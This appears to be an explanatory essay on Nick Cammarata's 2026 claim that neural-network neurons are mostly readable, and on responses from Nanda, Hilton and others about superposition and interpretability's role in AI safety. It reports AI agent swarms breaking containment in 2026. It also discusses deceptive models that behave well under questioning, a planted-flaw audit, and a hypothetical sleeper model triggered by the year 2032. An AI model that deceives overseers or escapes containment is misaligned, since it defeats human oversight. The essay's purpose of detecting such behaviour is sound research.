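# Reactions to Nick Cammarata's 2026 interpretability claims and what they mean for AI safety

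## What Cammarata claimed, and why it matters for safety

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, which a training process has adjusted until the model predicts text well, and no one can say what most of them do. Since about 2020, much of the field has assumed that the model's most obvious parts, its neurons, are too jumbled to read one by one, so researchers must first translate them into a tidier set of parts. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire who had helped to establish this assumption, published an essay arguing that it is mostly wrong.

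The essay spread quickly. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, mentions one researcher who called it a major moment in scientific history, another who called it the most important AI paper of the year, and some who were not convinced. The timing probably helped it spread. Over the summer of 2026, it became known that swarms of AI agents built by leading companies had broken containment and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the companies noticing, and the industry wanted better ways to monitor its products.

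### Why anyone wants to read a model's internals

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out the safety case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He starts from a difference between AI models and ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. But when a language model summarizes a financial document, nobody knows at any precise level why it picked one word over another. Developers set the conditions for training and then find out what it produces.

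This opacity makes some dangers hard to rule out. Training might produce a model that deceives people or seeks power, and talking to the model and watching what it does is least reliable for detecting this, because a deceptive model would behave well under questioning. Amodei compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Opacity also makes the danger hard to demonstrate. As of 2025, he wrote, nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world settings, because nobody could catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. People were left with theoretical arguments, which some found compelling and others laughable. He also argues that developers can only discover jailbreaks, the tricks users use to get a model to do what its developers have forbidden, by stumbling on them one at a time. Someone who could see inside the model might be able to block them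 systematically.

Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI, a checkup with a high probability of finding tendencies to lie, seek power or give way to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems they found, and scan it again. He cited a small trial in which Anthropic had one team plant a flaw in a model, such as a habit of exploiting a loophole in a task, and asked several other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei bet that a true MRI would arrive within five to ten years, and he worried that AI might become very powerful before then.

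Cammarata's essay also describes an obstacle that blocked progress for a while and that he thinks the field misdiagnosed. When Anthropic's researchers first looked inside language models, they could read a few neurons right away, but the vast majority seemed to respond to a mishmash of unrelated words and concepts.

### Neurons, circuits and superposition

A neuron is one unit of a network. It takes in numbers from earlier units, weighs them, combines them and puts out a single number, its activation, which depends on the input the network is processing. In a language model the term usually means, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, define it, a hidden unit of an MLP layer. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron. These layers work on each piece of text separately, after other layers have moved information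 between the pieces.)

The simplest way to find out what a neuron does is to run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that produce the highest activations. If they are all photographs of cars, the neuron is presumably a car detector. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "there is a car here". Researchers can then trace the neuron's connections to learn how it detects cars. Amodei describes a car detector in an early image model that uses input from wheel detectors to detect wheels in the lower part of the car, and combines this with other visual signals. Connected neurons that carry out a computation together, like these, are called a circuit.

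This works well as long as each neuron has one recognizable function. A polysemantic neuron appears to have several unrelated functions. If half the images that activate a neuron most strongly show cats and the other half show cars, an observer learns little from knowing that the neuron is active, and every circuit that runs through it becomes ambiguous too.

The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own overlapping combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Three neurons form only three pairs, but *n* neurons form *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so ten thousand form nearly fifty million. However, if a cat is sitting on a chair, all three neurons fire, and it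 is impossible to tell from the activations whether there is also bread. Features can therefore share neurons safely only if they rarely occur together, so if superposition is right, we should expect neurons that respond to unrelated things.

The general version uses directions instead of pairs. The activations of *n* neurons are the coordinates of a point in an *n*-dimensional space, and a feature is a direction in that space. At most *n* directions can be perpendicular to one another, but when *n* is large, far more can be nearly perpendicular, and their small overlaps cause only a little interference.

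If networks work this way, researchers need to recover the directions instead of reading neurons. Their main tool for that has been the sparse autoencoder, a second model trained on the activations of the first. It learns many more features than there are neurons, and training pushes it to reproduce each set of activations closely while combining as few features as it can. Amodei reports that Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". When its researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Amodei guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be a small fraction.

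Researchers moved away from neurons partly because of polysemanticity. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two other reasons: representations appear to change from one layer of a model to the next, and some computations, such as recalling a fact, appear to be spread over many neurons. But polysemanticity came first, and Cammarata's essay is mainly about it.

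### The old evidence, read again

Cammarata used to work at OpenAI. He wrote *Zoom In* (2020) with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and four other colleagues. The article set out the program of reading networks neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit, and introduced superposition as a phenomenon that researchers had seen in a real network. It studied InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that became a standard test subject in early interpretability research. In 2023 Cammarata started OpenAI's project to use one language model to explain the neurons of another. According to *Media Monitor*, he had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail.

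Cammarata calls *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* an informal research essay and a working hypothesis. He claims that the field, himself included, misread the examples that persuaded it.

The most famous of them is a neuron in InceptionV1, number 4e:55, that responds strongly to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years it was the standard example of a neuron with two unrelated jobs. Cammarata now thinks it has one job, detecting a pointed V shape that opens outward, which cat faces and car fronts share. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the essay, reports that the neuron also responds to the outline of a fox's face and to certain rising flames and jets of water. Soft, round shapes suppress it.

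The researchers missed this partly because of a technique called feature visualization, in which a program starts from a meaningless image and adjusts the pixels step by step to maximize a chosen neuron's activation. The result is supposed to show what the neuron responds to. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the Leiphone reporter 高 (2026) explains that the procedure takes shortcuts. The training images contained many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur crept into the synthetic pictures, and people who looked at them saw an animal neuron. Cammarata's team adjusted the procedure so that its images had to activate the network along the same paths as real photographs do. They also looked at what lowers the neuron's activation as well as what raises it, and the round things at the bottom of the range helped them make sense of the pointed things at the top.

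The second example matters more for the theory. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread out into a set of dog neurons. They took this for a direct observation of superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of neurons meant for something else, from which later neurons could read it back out. *Zoom In* presented this circuit. Cammarata writes that it was the only one the article showed and the only one he saw, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. When he re-examined it, he found that no later neuron reads the combination. According to 高, the team traced the signals and cut connections one at a time, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is facing the camera head-on, with its two sides symmetrical. Dogs and cars are both often photographed this way. The circuit passes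 this information to the parts of the network that recognize dogs and to the parts that recognize cars.

InceptionV1's last layer had seemed so full of arbitrary mixtures that almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret (高 gives the estimate at the time as 5%). Cammarata blames the network's design, saying that its later layers "overflow". Since 2014, engineers have changed how they build image networks so that deep layers learn better. He applied such improvements and retrained the network, keeping the model size and training data the same. He counts 99 to 100% of the neurons in the new last layer as easily interpretable. DeepTech深科技 identifies the modern design as ConvNeXt, a type of image network with residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it back in afterwards. Cammarata calls the result the first non-trivial neural network that he feels he mostly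 understands.

He also trained versions of it across a 300-fold range of sizes, which bears directly on the superposition hypothesis. As he states it, a network ordinarily learns by grouping related things together, but once it runs out of neurons, it starts grouping unrelated things because they don't interfere with each other. Small networks should therefore mix unrelated things the most. Cammarata reports that they were legible too, only coarser. A small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has several neurons, each for a particular kind.

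A harsher test gave the same result. He cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual path around it, he notes, so the signal had to pass through those ten neurons. If a shortage of neurons makes a network combine unrelated features in the same neurons, it should have happened here. Instead, the retrained layer had neurons with broad but recognizable roles. One detected curves and rings in general, replacing ten earlier detectors that had each detected curves at a particular angle. Two others covered the various kinds of circle.

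The essay also reports poor results for sparse autoencoders. 高 reports that the features they extracted responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, although the method is meant to produce narrower ones. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, mentions that the autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. These findings are in tension with earlier work on the same network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders revealed curve detectors that nobody had found by looking at single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts.

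Cammarata concedes that if a network is knotted, training a second model may be the only way to untangle it. But he argues that there was no knot in the cases that convinced people there was one. This leaves open whether other cases have one, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has objected that superposition may still be real.

### The figures for language models

Safety researchers worry mostly about language models, and earlier results for those were even worse. Cammarata cites two from 2023. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, a rater scored neurons for interpretability on a scale that ran up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In Cammarata's own project at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote explanations for the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2, and the team checked how well each explanation predicted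 the neuron's activations. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

He contrasts these with preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles do one main job, many with a few minor offshoots of it, about 7% do two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He saw similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and left the details to the companion paper, which Goodfire published in November.

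Cammarata's 90% is a share of neuron poles, not of whole neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a neuron pole as each sign of a neuron's activation. A neuron in a model like Qwen3 multiplies two quantities, and the product can be positive or negative, so the same neuron can do one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. A neuron with one clear job at each pole therefore counts as two clean poles, even if the jobs are unrelated.

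DeepTech深科技 warns against reading the 1.7% and 90% figures as a fifty-fold improvement in interpretability over three years, because the two projects used different models, tools and standards, and their ideas of what counts as a single function may differ too. Cammarata also explains in a long footnote that his number depends on the depth of the layer, on what one regards as "one thing" (such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count once or twice), and most of all on how many of a neuron's weaker activations one includes. One of his neurons responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to stories of voyages in general and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Another responds most strongly to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. An auditor who checked only the strongest activations would find one function for each neuron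 and miss the several related ones that appear at weaker activations.

The tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. The Titanic neuron at first seemed to respond to some unrelated things, but the software judged each activation only by the preceding text, and often the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". In the sets that Cammarata examined more closely, and considering strong activations, about 97% were something other than an arbitrary mixture, though he adds that these are "relatively small samples". He had at one point removed the overall score from the essay, but restored it because early readers felt unanchored without a rough number, and he advised them to treat it as a rough guide.

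Qwen3-32B has too many neurons for people to inspect by hand, so AI agents did much of the inspection. In 2023, GPT-4 mostly summarized lists of activations. According to DeepTech深科技, the newer agents propose what a neuron does, check its connections, design experiments and look for counterexamples. In one blind test, an agent writes a description of a neuron, and a second agent, which has no access to the neuron or its activations, has to invent text that will activate it. Some of these texts produced stronger activations than anything the team had found in a collection of more than ten billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

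In a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons, agents used the existing descriptions to write texts that should activate each neuron and texts with a similar meaning that should not. For the descriptions the team could evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, as did 11% of the texts meant not to. This is decent evidence that the descriptions capture something real about the neurons, but weaker evidence that they are complete, since a description can predict many examples correctly and still omit something else the neuron does.

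### Recursive generalization

Even by Cammarata's count, many neurons respond to things that do not obviously belong together. He needs an explanation for them other than superposition, and he proposes one he calls recursive generalization. In his account, a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then develops offshoots, which develop their own, like the branches of a tree.

His example is a neuron in a language model that at first detected the letters "iy". It grew to also detect "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain "iy". Someone who had not watched the neuron grow might well take it for an arbitrary mixture, because they would not have seen the two small steps, the first by spelling and the second by meaning. 高 retells another case, in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow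 things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

Cammarata traces the idea to what he calls a forgotten subsection of *Multimodal Neurons* (2021), a paper he worked on at OpenAI. He had not watched neurons develop during training at the time, but he has since, and he reports that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He retrained InceptionV1 in its original design, including its messy deep layers, and followed the least legible neurons he could find. He found that they were growing into neighboring territory that made sense.

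Superposition and recursive generalization both allow one neuron to respond to several things, but they explain it differently. Cammarata thinks this difference matters much more than the exact percentages. Under superposition, the network could have packed its features in many other ways that were almost as good, so a researcher who knows that a neuron responds to A knows almost nothing about what else it responds to. Under recursive generalization, the neuron's other responses are connected to A by steps that a researcher can look for. Researchers can read such a neuron without first translating it into something else, though this may take patience and often a look at its place in the circuit.

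### From readable neurons to alignment

Cammarata's conclusion is about interpretability, whose outlook he writes "may be far better than I'd feared". He wants researchers to return to "rapid normal science" on the network itself: looking at neurons and circuits, watching data flow through them, and having large numbers of AI agents run experiments to test the explanations. The benefit for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, would come through this research. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon made that link explicit, and 高 quotes him as writing that alignment could at last become a normal science. According to DeepTech深科技, researchers could trace the neurons and circuits behind a particular decision, look there for faulty reasoning, abnormal goals or deception, and intervene on what they found. Engineers could also check what a round of training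 had changed inside a model.

Amodei wrote in 2025 that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, one could still ask "So what?", because there would be a gap between the theory and its practical use. Experiments like the one with the planted flaw were a first attempt to close that gap. Cammarata's essay is about the earlier stage of finding out what the parts are. In Africa's summary, the most optimistic version of his hypothesis, that clean neurons could be most of what interpretability needs, is "highly speculative" for now.

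## Neel Nanda's objection: superposition may still be real

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was one of the best-known researchers to respond publicly to Cammarata. He called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news digest based on MIT Technology Review's coverage. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports another complaint, that the claim stretches "readable" too far. Both are reporters' paraphrases, so their exact wording deserves little weight. A finding can be correct and still change little, and it can also depend on a generous standard, such as one that counts a neuron as readable when it has one main function and a handful of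 offshoots.

Someone could accept every neuron description in the essay and still agree with Nanda. Superposition is a hypothesis about how many features a network holds and how it arranges them, and it could be true of a network whose neurons mostly make sense. Shone and Dunlap cite a related 2023 paper by Nanda and his colleagues for the observation that language models seem to spread the recall of a fact over many neurons. In the digest, Cammarata accepts that some people have taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

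### Three features in two dimensions

To store a feature, a network adds that feature's direction to its activations. To read it back, a later neuron multiplies each activation by a matching weight and sums the results (the dot product). If every direction has length 1, a feature that is present contributes 1 to its own reading. Any other feature present at the same time adds interference equal to the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Perpendicular directions have a cosine of 0, so they don't interfere. But a two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature has to interfere with at least one of them.

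The fairest arrangement puts the three directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of A and B is 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × (√3/2) = −0.5, which is cos 120°, and the other two pairs give the same number. The readings then depend on what is present:

| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
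| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, and B at half strength | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many networks use neurons that turn negative numbers into zero. These neurons change the top row to 1, 0, 0, so the network recovers A perfectly. But when A and B occur together at full strength, the network recovers each at only half strength. If B occurs at half strength alongside a full-strength A, the network doesn't recover B at all. If all three occur at full strength, their directions cancel, and the network can't distinguish this input from one with none of them.

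Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often the features coincide. Suppose each occurs independently with probability *p*. Then two or more occur together with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The alternative is to give A and B a dimension each and ignore C, which fails whenever C occurs, with probability *p*. If *p* is 1%, the triangle fails on about 0.03% of inputs and the alternative on 1%. If *p* is 50%, they both fail half the time, and for more common features it is better to ignore C. (This counts every failure as equally bad, which real training does not do.)

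In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks and saw an abrupt switch of this general kind, a phase change between storing features in superposition and not doing so. The stored features formed regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. The networks could also do some simple computations in superposition. So superposition does happen in some networks, but the researchers wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

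Features interfere more when they are packed more tightly. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) describes two neurons that hold five concepts, including dog, heart and apple. In a regular pentagon, neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, so they interfere by cos 72°, or about +0.31. Because this interference is positive, setting negative readings to zero no longer removes it, and dog and heart together can be mistaken for apple. The post also describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a small network had to store 400 features in 30 neurons.

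Higher dimensions have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions. With *n* = 10,000 neurons, we can pick a direction by tossing a coin for each neuron, plus for heads and minus for tails. The cosine between two such directions is the share of neurons on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. This is typically within about 1/√*n*, or 0.01, of zero. To reach a cosine of 0.1, the two directions would have to agree on 5,500 neurons, ten standard deviations above the average. By a standard bound, *n* dimensions have room for at least exp(*n*ε²/4) directions in which the cosine between any two is at most ε in size. For *n* = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this is *e*²⁵, or about 70 billion.

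However, the network can't use many of these features at once. If *k* features are present, their small interferences add up like random steps to about √(*k*/*n*). A hundred simultaneous features produce noise of about 0.1, which a neuron can filter out. Ten thousand produce noise of about 1, as large as the signal. Superposition therefore requires each feature to be rarely present, but the total number of features can be enormous.

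### Unrelated jobs and scattered features

IBTimes UK presented the dispute as one over whether most neurons are readable. This conflated the claim that a single neuron responds to several unrelated features (polysemanticity) with the claim that the network spreads a single feature over many neurons. Superposition would produce both effects, but each can also occur without the other, and neither requires superposition.

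Suppose a network has two neurons and only two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are perpendicular, so both features fit without interfering. Each neuron is still polysemantic, responding to both features, but only because the features don't line up with the neurons. A researcher could fix this by rotating the axes by 45 degrees so that each feature has its own axis. With three features in two dimensions, no rotation can give every feature its own axis.

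Readable neurons can also coexist with superposition. If the two coordinates in the triangle above are two neurons, the positive pole of neuron 1 responds only to A, and its negative pole responds to B and C. Neuron 2 responds to B at its positive pole and to C at its negative pole. Three of the four poles therefore respond to a single feature, so by Cammarata's way of counting poles this network would be 75% clean, even though it represents three features with two neurons. The example is tiny, and I chose an angle that makes the poles clean. A network with a hundred features per neuron could not have poles this clean, because each neuron has only two.

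Weak activations leave a larger loophole. A feature spread evenly over 100 neurons activates each one only 1/√100, or a tenth, as strongly as it would activate a neuron of its own. A later neuron that reads all 100 still gets the full signal, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. But an auditor who looks only at the strongest activations of any one of those neurons will miss the feature, because those activations come from whatever else the neuron does. Cammarata calls the treatment of weak activations a big factor in his 90% figure. That figure is good evidence that neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when they fire strongly, but much weaker evidence about what the network might represent in the faint activity of many neurons at once.

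The disagreement is also partly about what "superposition" means. Cammarata is arguing against the principle that a network short of neurons learns to mix unrelated things, and clean neurons are direct evidence against it. Clean neurons don't rule out the geometry Elhage and colleagues describe, which requires only more features than dimensions.

### The car-and-dog circuit

Cammarata's reply starts with the 2019 circuit that first made superposition look real. He and Olah thought the network was putting the car in "a high-dimensional hiding place" among the dog neurons, and that later neurons would retrieve it.

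For that to be right, the network has to write the car into the combination of dog neurons, and some later neuron has to have weights that match the combination and recover the car from it. The connections from the car feature showed the writing, but Cammarata could not find a later neuron that did the reading. In terms of the triangle, the network added something to the activations, but no later neuron took the dot product that would turn it back into "car". He now regards the circuit as ordinary generalization and composition.

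This is a strong rebuttal of the example. If no later part of the network reads the car information from the dog neurons, the network isn't using them to store it, and anyone with the model can check this by following the same connections. The argument is weaker as a case against superposition in general. If superposition were common, one might expect somebody to have published a second such circuit by now, and Cammarata knows of none. But he also says that the researchers who moved on to sparse autoencoders usually ignored the original network, so few people may have been looking. A feature spread thinly over a hundred neurons would also have only a small effect on any single connection, making it much harder to spot than a car feature in a few dog neurons.

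### Whether the reply reaches language models

InceptionV1 sorts photographs into a thousand categories. A language model has to deal with a huge number of names, phrases and facts, most of which are absent from any given text. Sharing neurons causes little interference under those conditions, so a language model could use superposition even if an image model does not. The car-and-dog result shows how easily experts can misread a mixture, but it doesn't establish whether a different kind of network uses superposition.

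Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship program, tested language models directly and separated the question of whether a neuron does unrelated jobs from the question of scattering. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. The output is useful to study because a neuron adds the same list of numbers every time, scaled up or down and sometimes with the sign reversed. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires on a question about password-cracking software and on a question about the Bible. It looks like a mixture judging by its inputs, but its output does one thing, which is to push the model toward the word "John". The software is called John the Ripper, and John is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

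In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's view of polysemanticity with evidence from language models. Their result on scattering is closer to the older view, because they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A network that stores a fact this way is combining meaningful parts, as a sentence combines words, rather than spreading the concept of a car across unrelated dog neurons. This also suggests how a model might store more facts than it has neurons without any neuron representing an arbitrary set of concepts.

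Nine months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. If each neuron mixed many unrelated features, a sparse autoencoder should need far fewer parts than the neurons to describe a computation. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and used this to trace circuits through neurons alone. This removes one practical reason for preferring autoencoders, but it doesn't show that neurons are the right units, since an autoencoder may also miss the features the model uses.

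Superposition might also be real, but in the residual stream rather than the MLP neurons. Each layer of a language model reads from this stream, a running list of numbers, and adds its own results to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a well-trained model near its full capacity to compress features in the stream by using almost perpendicular directions, but not in its MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. She also cites a Goodfire method for splitting a model's parameters into components, which yielded fewer working components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the MLPs computed in superposition, one would expect more components than neurons.

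The sizes of the two parts make her position plausible. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, about 459,000 in total, and they all write into a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. With 112 neurons per dimension, their output directions must overlap unless most of the neurons duplicate one another. So if Cammarata is right that neurons have distinct, readable functions, superposition in the residual stream becomes more likely. A researcher could then read what each neuron does and still have to separate overlapping directions to read what the model carries from one layer to the next.

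In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) questions the assumption behind all of this geometry that features are directions. He tested it with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. If a direction stands for a feature, adding more of it should give more of the same feature. But Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each work for one task, but whose sum steers the model toward an unrelated third. He grants that ordinary steering often works well, and because he trained these vectors to behave oddly, they show more about what a model can do with a direction than about what it usually does. Still, if a direction can mean four things at four strengths, counting directions is a poor way to count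 features, which is a problem for both sides of the argument about superposition.

### Evidence that could separate the two views

The most direct evidence for superposition in neurons would be a second circuit, this time including a later neuron that uses the superposed feature. A researcher would look for a later neuron whose weights match a combination of earlier neurons with unrelated functions, then disturb that combination while leaving each earlier neuron's main function intact. If the later neuron stopped responding to the feature, that would show the network had been storing it in the combination.

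Another test is to measure how often the things that share a neuron occur together. Superposition causes little interference only when features rarely occur together, so a network that uses it should put such features in the same neuron. Recursive generalization predicts that neurons will instead combine related things, like the Titanic and steam engines, which often appear in the same passage. Researchers can measure this without having to judge whether two things are related.

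That would be useful, because judgments of relatedness are easy to skew. A determined observer can find a V shape in both a cat and a car, or a chain of steps from rapeseed flowers to broccoli. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept, and that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. A blind trial would help. Agents would have to explain the connection between things that share a neuron, with pairs taken from two different neurons mixed in. If they found equally convincing links in the mismatched pairs, the links in the real ones would be weak evidence of a relationship. Watching neurons grow during training is a better safeguard, because it shows whether an offshoot develops from the earlier pattern.

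Tigges and colleagues also listed in advance three findings that would have counted against their claims. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, so that the meaningful units would be clusters of neurons or directions. Neurons might respond strongly to such a wide range of inputs that no short description covers it. Or it might be impossible to describe neurons precisely enough to predict when they fire. The first possibility is the closest to superposition, and the paper tests it by switching off weak activations, which makes the model's predictions only modestly worse. But superposition is most useful for rare features, and a rare fact contributes almost nothing to an average over ordinary text. The experiment would bear more directly on superposition if it also tested whether the model, with its weak activations switched off, could still recall thousands of obscure facts that it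 had known before.

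## Jacob Hilton and Chris Potts: how much of a model is understood

Even if Cammarata is right about individual neurons, people may still understand very little about the models they belong to. 商傳媒's *前OpenAI研究員發文震動AI界 主張神經網路可解釋性* (2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on The Atlantic, relays Nanda's remark that approximating what each neuron does is not the same as understanding how the whole network works. Jacob Hilton raised a similar objection. According to *Media Monitor*, he estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings, and complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

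Hilton is executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theoretical foundations of mechanistic interpretability. His MATS profile page, *Jacob Hilton*, mentions a PhD in set theory and earlier work at OpenAI, some of it on interpretability, so he is criticizing claims about his own field. The press accounts of his remark don't explain how he arrived at 0.01%. It is hard to see how anyone could calculate such a figure, since researchers have no agreed unit for measuring understanding. It is probably best read as "almost nothing".

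### Labels and computations

Cammarata estimates that 90% of the neuron poles in one language model have one main job. His figure is about when neurons fire, while Hilton's is about explaining how the parts of a model work together to produce what it does. Someone could do very well at the first and very badly at the second.

Suppose an AI agent contains three neurons that a researcher has labeled perfectly. One fires when a password is visible, one when no human is in the conversation, and one when the agent has permission to send email. Each fires on one input in a thousand, independently of the others. A later neuron takes input from all three and sets off something harmful when it fires. If it fires only when all three are active, the harm occurs on one input in a billion. If any one is enough, the harm occurs on about 0.3% of inputs, or three million times as often. The three labels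 are the same in both cases, so the researcher has to look at the later neuron's weights and threshold to tell which case applies. Labeling the later neuron by watching it fire might not work, because in the one-in-a-billion case it would probably never fire during the study.

This is a variation on an example in Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, where a network's output depends on three independent conditions all being true. ARC uses it to explain what it means by understanding. Someone who understands a network's structure should be able to estimate properties of its outputs far more efficiently than by running it on random inputs and counting. With the numbers above, estimating the one-in-a-billion rate to within roughly 17% by counting would take about 33 billion random inputs. Someone who knew that the harm required all three conditions, and that they were independent,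 could run 100,000 inputs, see each condition about 100 times, and multiply the three rates to get an estimate of about the same precision.

ARC adds that it isn't talking about human understanding. A person can follow a rule with three conditions, but ARC expects to need far more sophisticated structure. By this standard, being able to read a neuron is progress only if it helps someone predict what the network will do.

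In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explained why ARC cares about such predictions. Some catastrophic behaviors may be too rare for random testing to find, yet become much more likely when the model's circumstances change. His example is a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A neuron for the year 2032 might be easy to find and label, but the label would look innocent because a model has ordinary reasons to keep track of dates. The danger would come from how later neurons used the information. Hilton argued that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising here than methods that only watch its behavior, so he shares Cammarata's interest in looking inside. But his team's language-model experiments used transformers (the standard design for language models) with one to four layers, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small model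 by current standards, has 32. This gap may partly explain why he rates the understanding of top models so low.

Counting connections between neurons is another way to measure the gap. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and each can influence any neuron in a later layer, which makes about 102 billion pairs. A team that had labeled every neuron and explained ten million of these pairs would have explained about 0.01% of them. Nothing indicates that Hilton counted this way, and the count exaggerates the problem, since in most pairs the earlier neuron probably has very little effect on the later one. The count also leaves out the attention layers, which move information between pieces of text and also need explaining.

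The field's original ambition was closer to Hilton's standard. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post, testingthewaters (2026) compares Goodfire's claims with an earlier paper by Elhage and colleagues, who aimed to reverse engineer a model's detailed computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped this would explain known safety problems, reveal new ones and perhaps help researchers anticipate problems in models that did not exist yet. Anticipating problems is the hardest of these to do with labels, because researchers derive labels mostly from text they have already run through the model.

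testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work but regrets that nobody knows whether its techniques apply to the leading laboratories' models, whose designs are not public. This is another reason why the two percentages don't contradict each other. Hilton was writing about top-tier models, and Cammarata's figure comes from an open one. He does report similar results for open models with up to trillions of parameters, so size alone is unlikely to be the obstacle, but an unfamiliar design could be.

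### A ten-step explanation

Small errors could add up quickly. As a rough calculation, suppose a researcher explains a model's decision as a chain of ten steps, each depending on the one before. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole explanation is right 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35%.

This is unfair to Cammarata in several ways. First, his 90% estimates how many poles have one main job, not how often a description is right. A pole with two related jobs counts against the 90%, but a researcher may still understand it well. Cammarata also says that 97% of strong activations are not arbitrary mixtures. If we use that figure instead, the chain holds about 74% of the time. The 97% doesn't measure accuracy either, but using it shows how much the result depends on the starting figure.

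Networks also don't have to work like chains. Several neurons often carry similar information, so an explanation can survive a mistake about one of them. Suppose each step depends on three neurons, the researcher reads each one correctly 90% of the time, and the step holds if at least two readings are right. Each step is then right 97.2% of the time, and all ten are right about 75% of the time. This again assumes independent errors. If one misleading tool produced all three readings, the extra neurons would help much less.

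The calculation also assumes that nobody checks the steps. In practice, a researcher can switch off a neuron, see whether the next one responds as the explanation predicts, and revise the explanation if it doesn't. If checking raised the accuracy of each step to 99%, the whole chain would be correct 90% of the time. Cammarata proposes doing a great deal of this checking.

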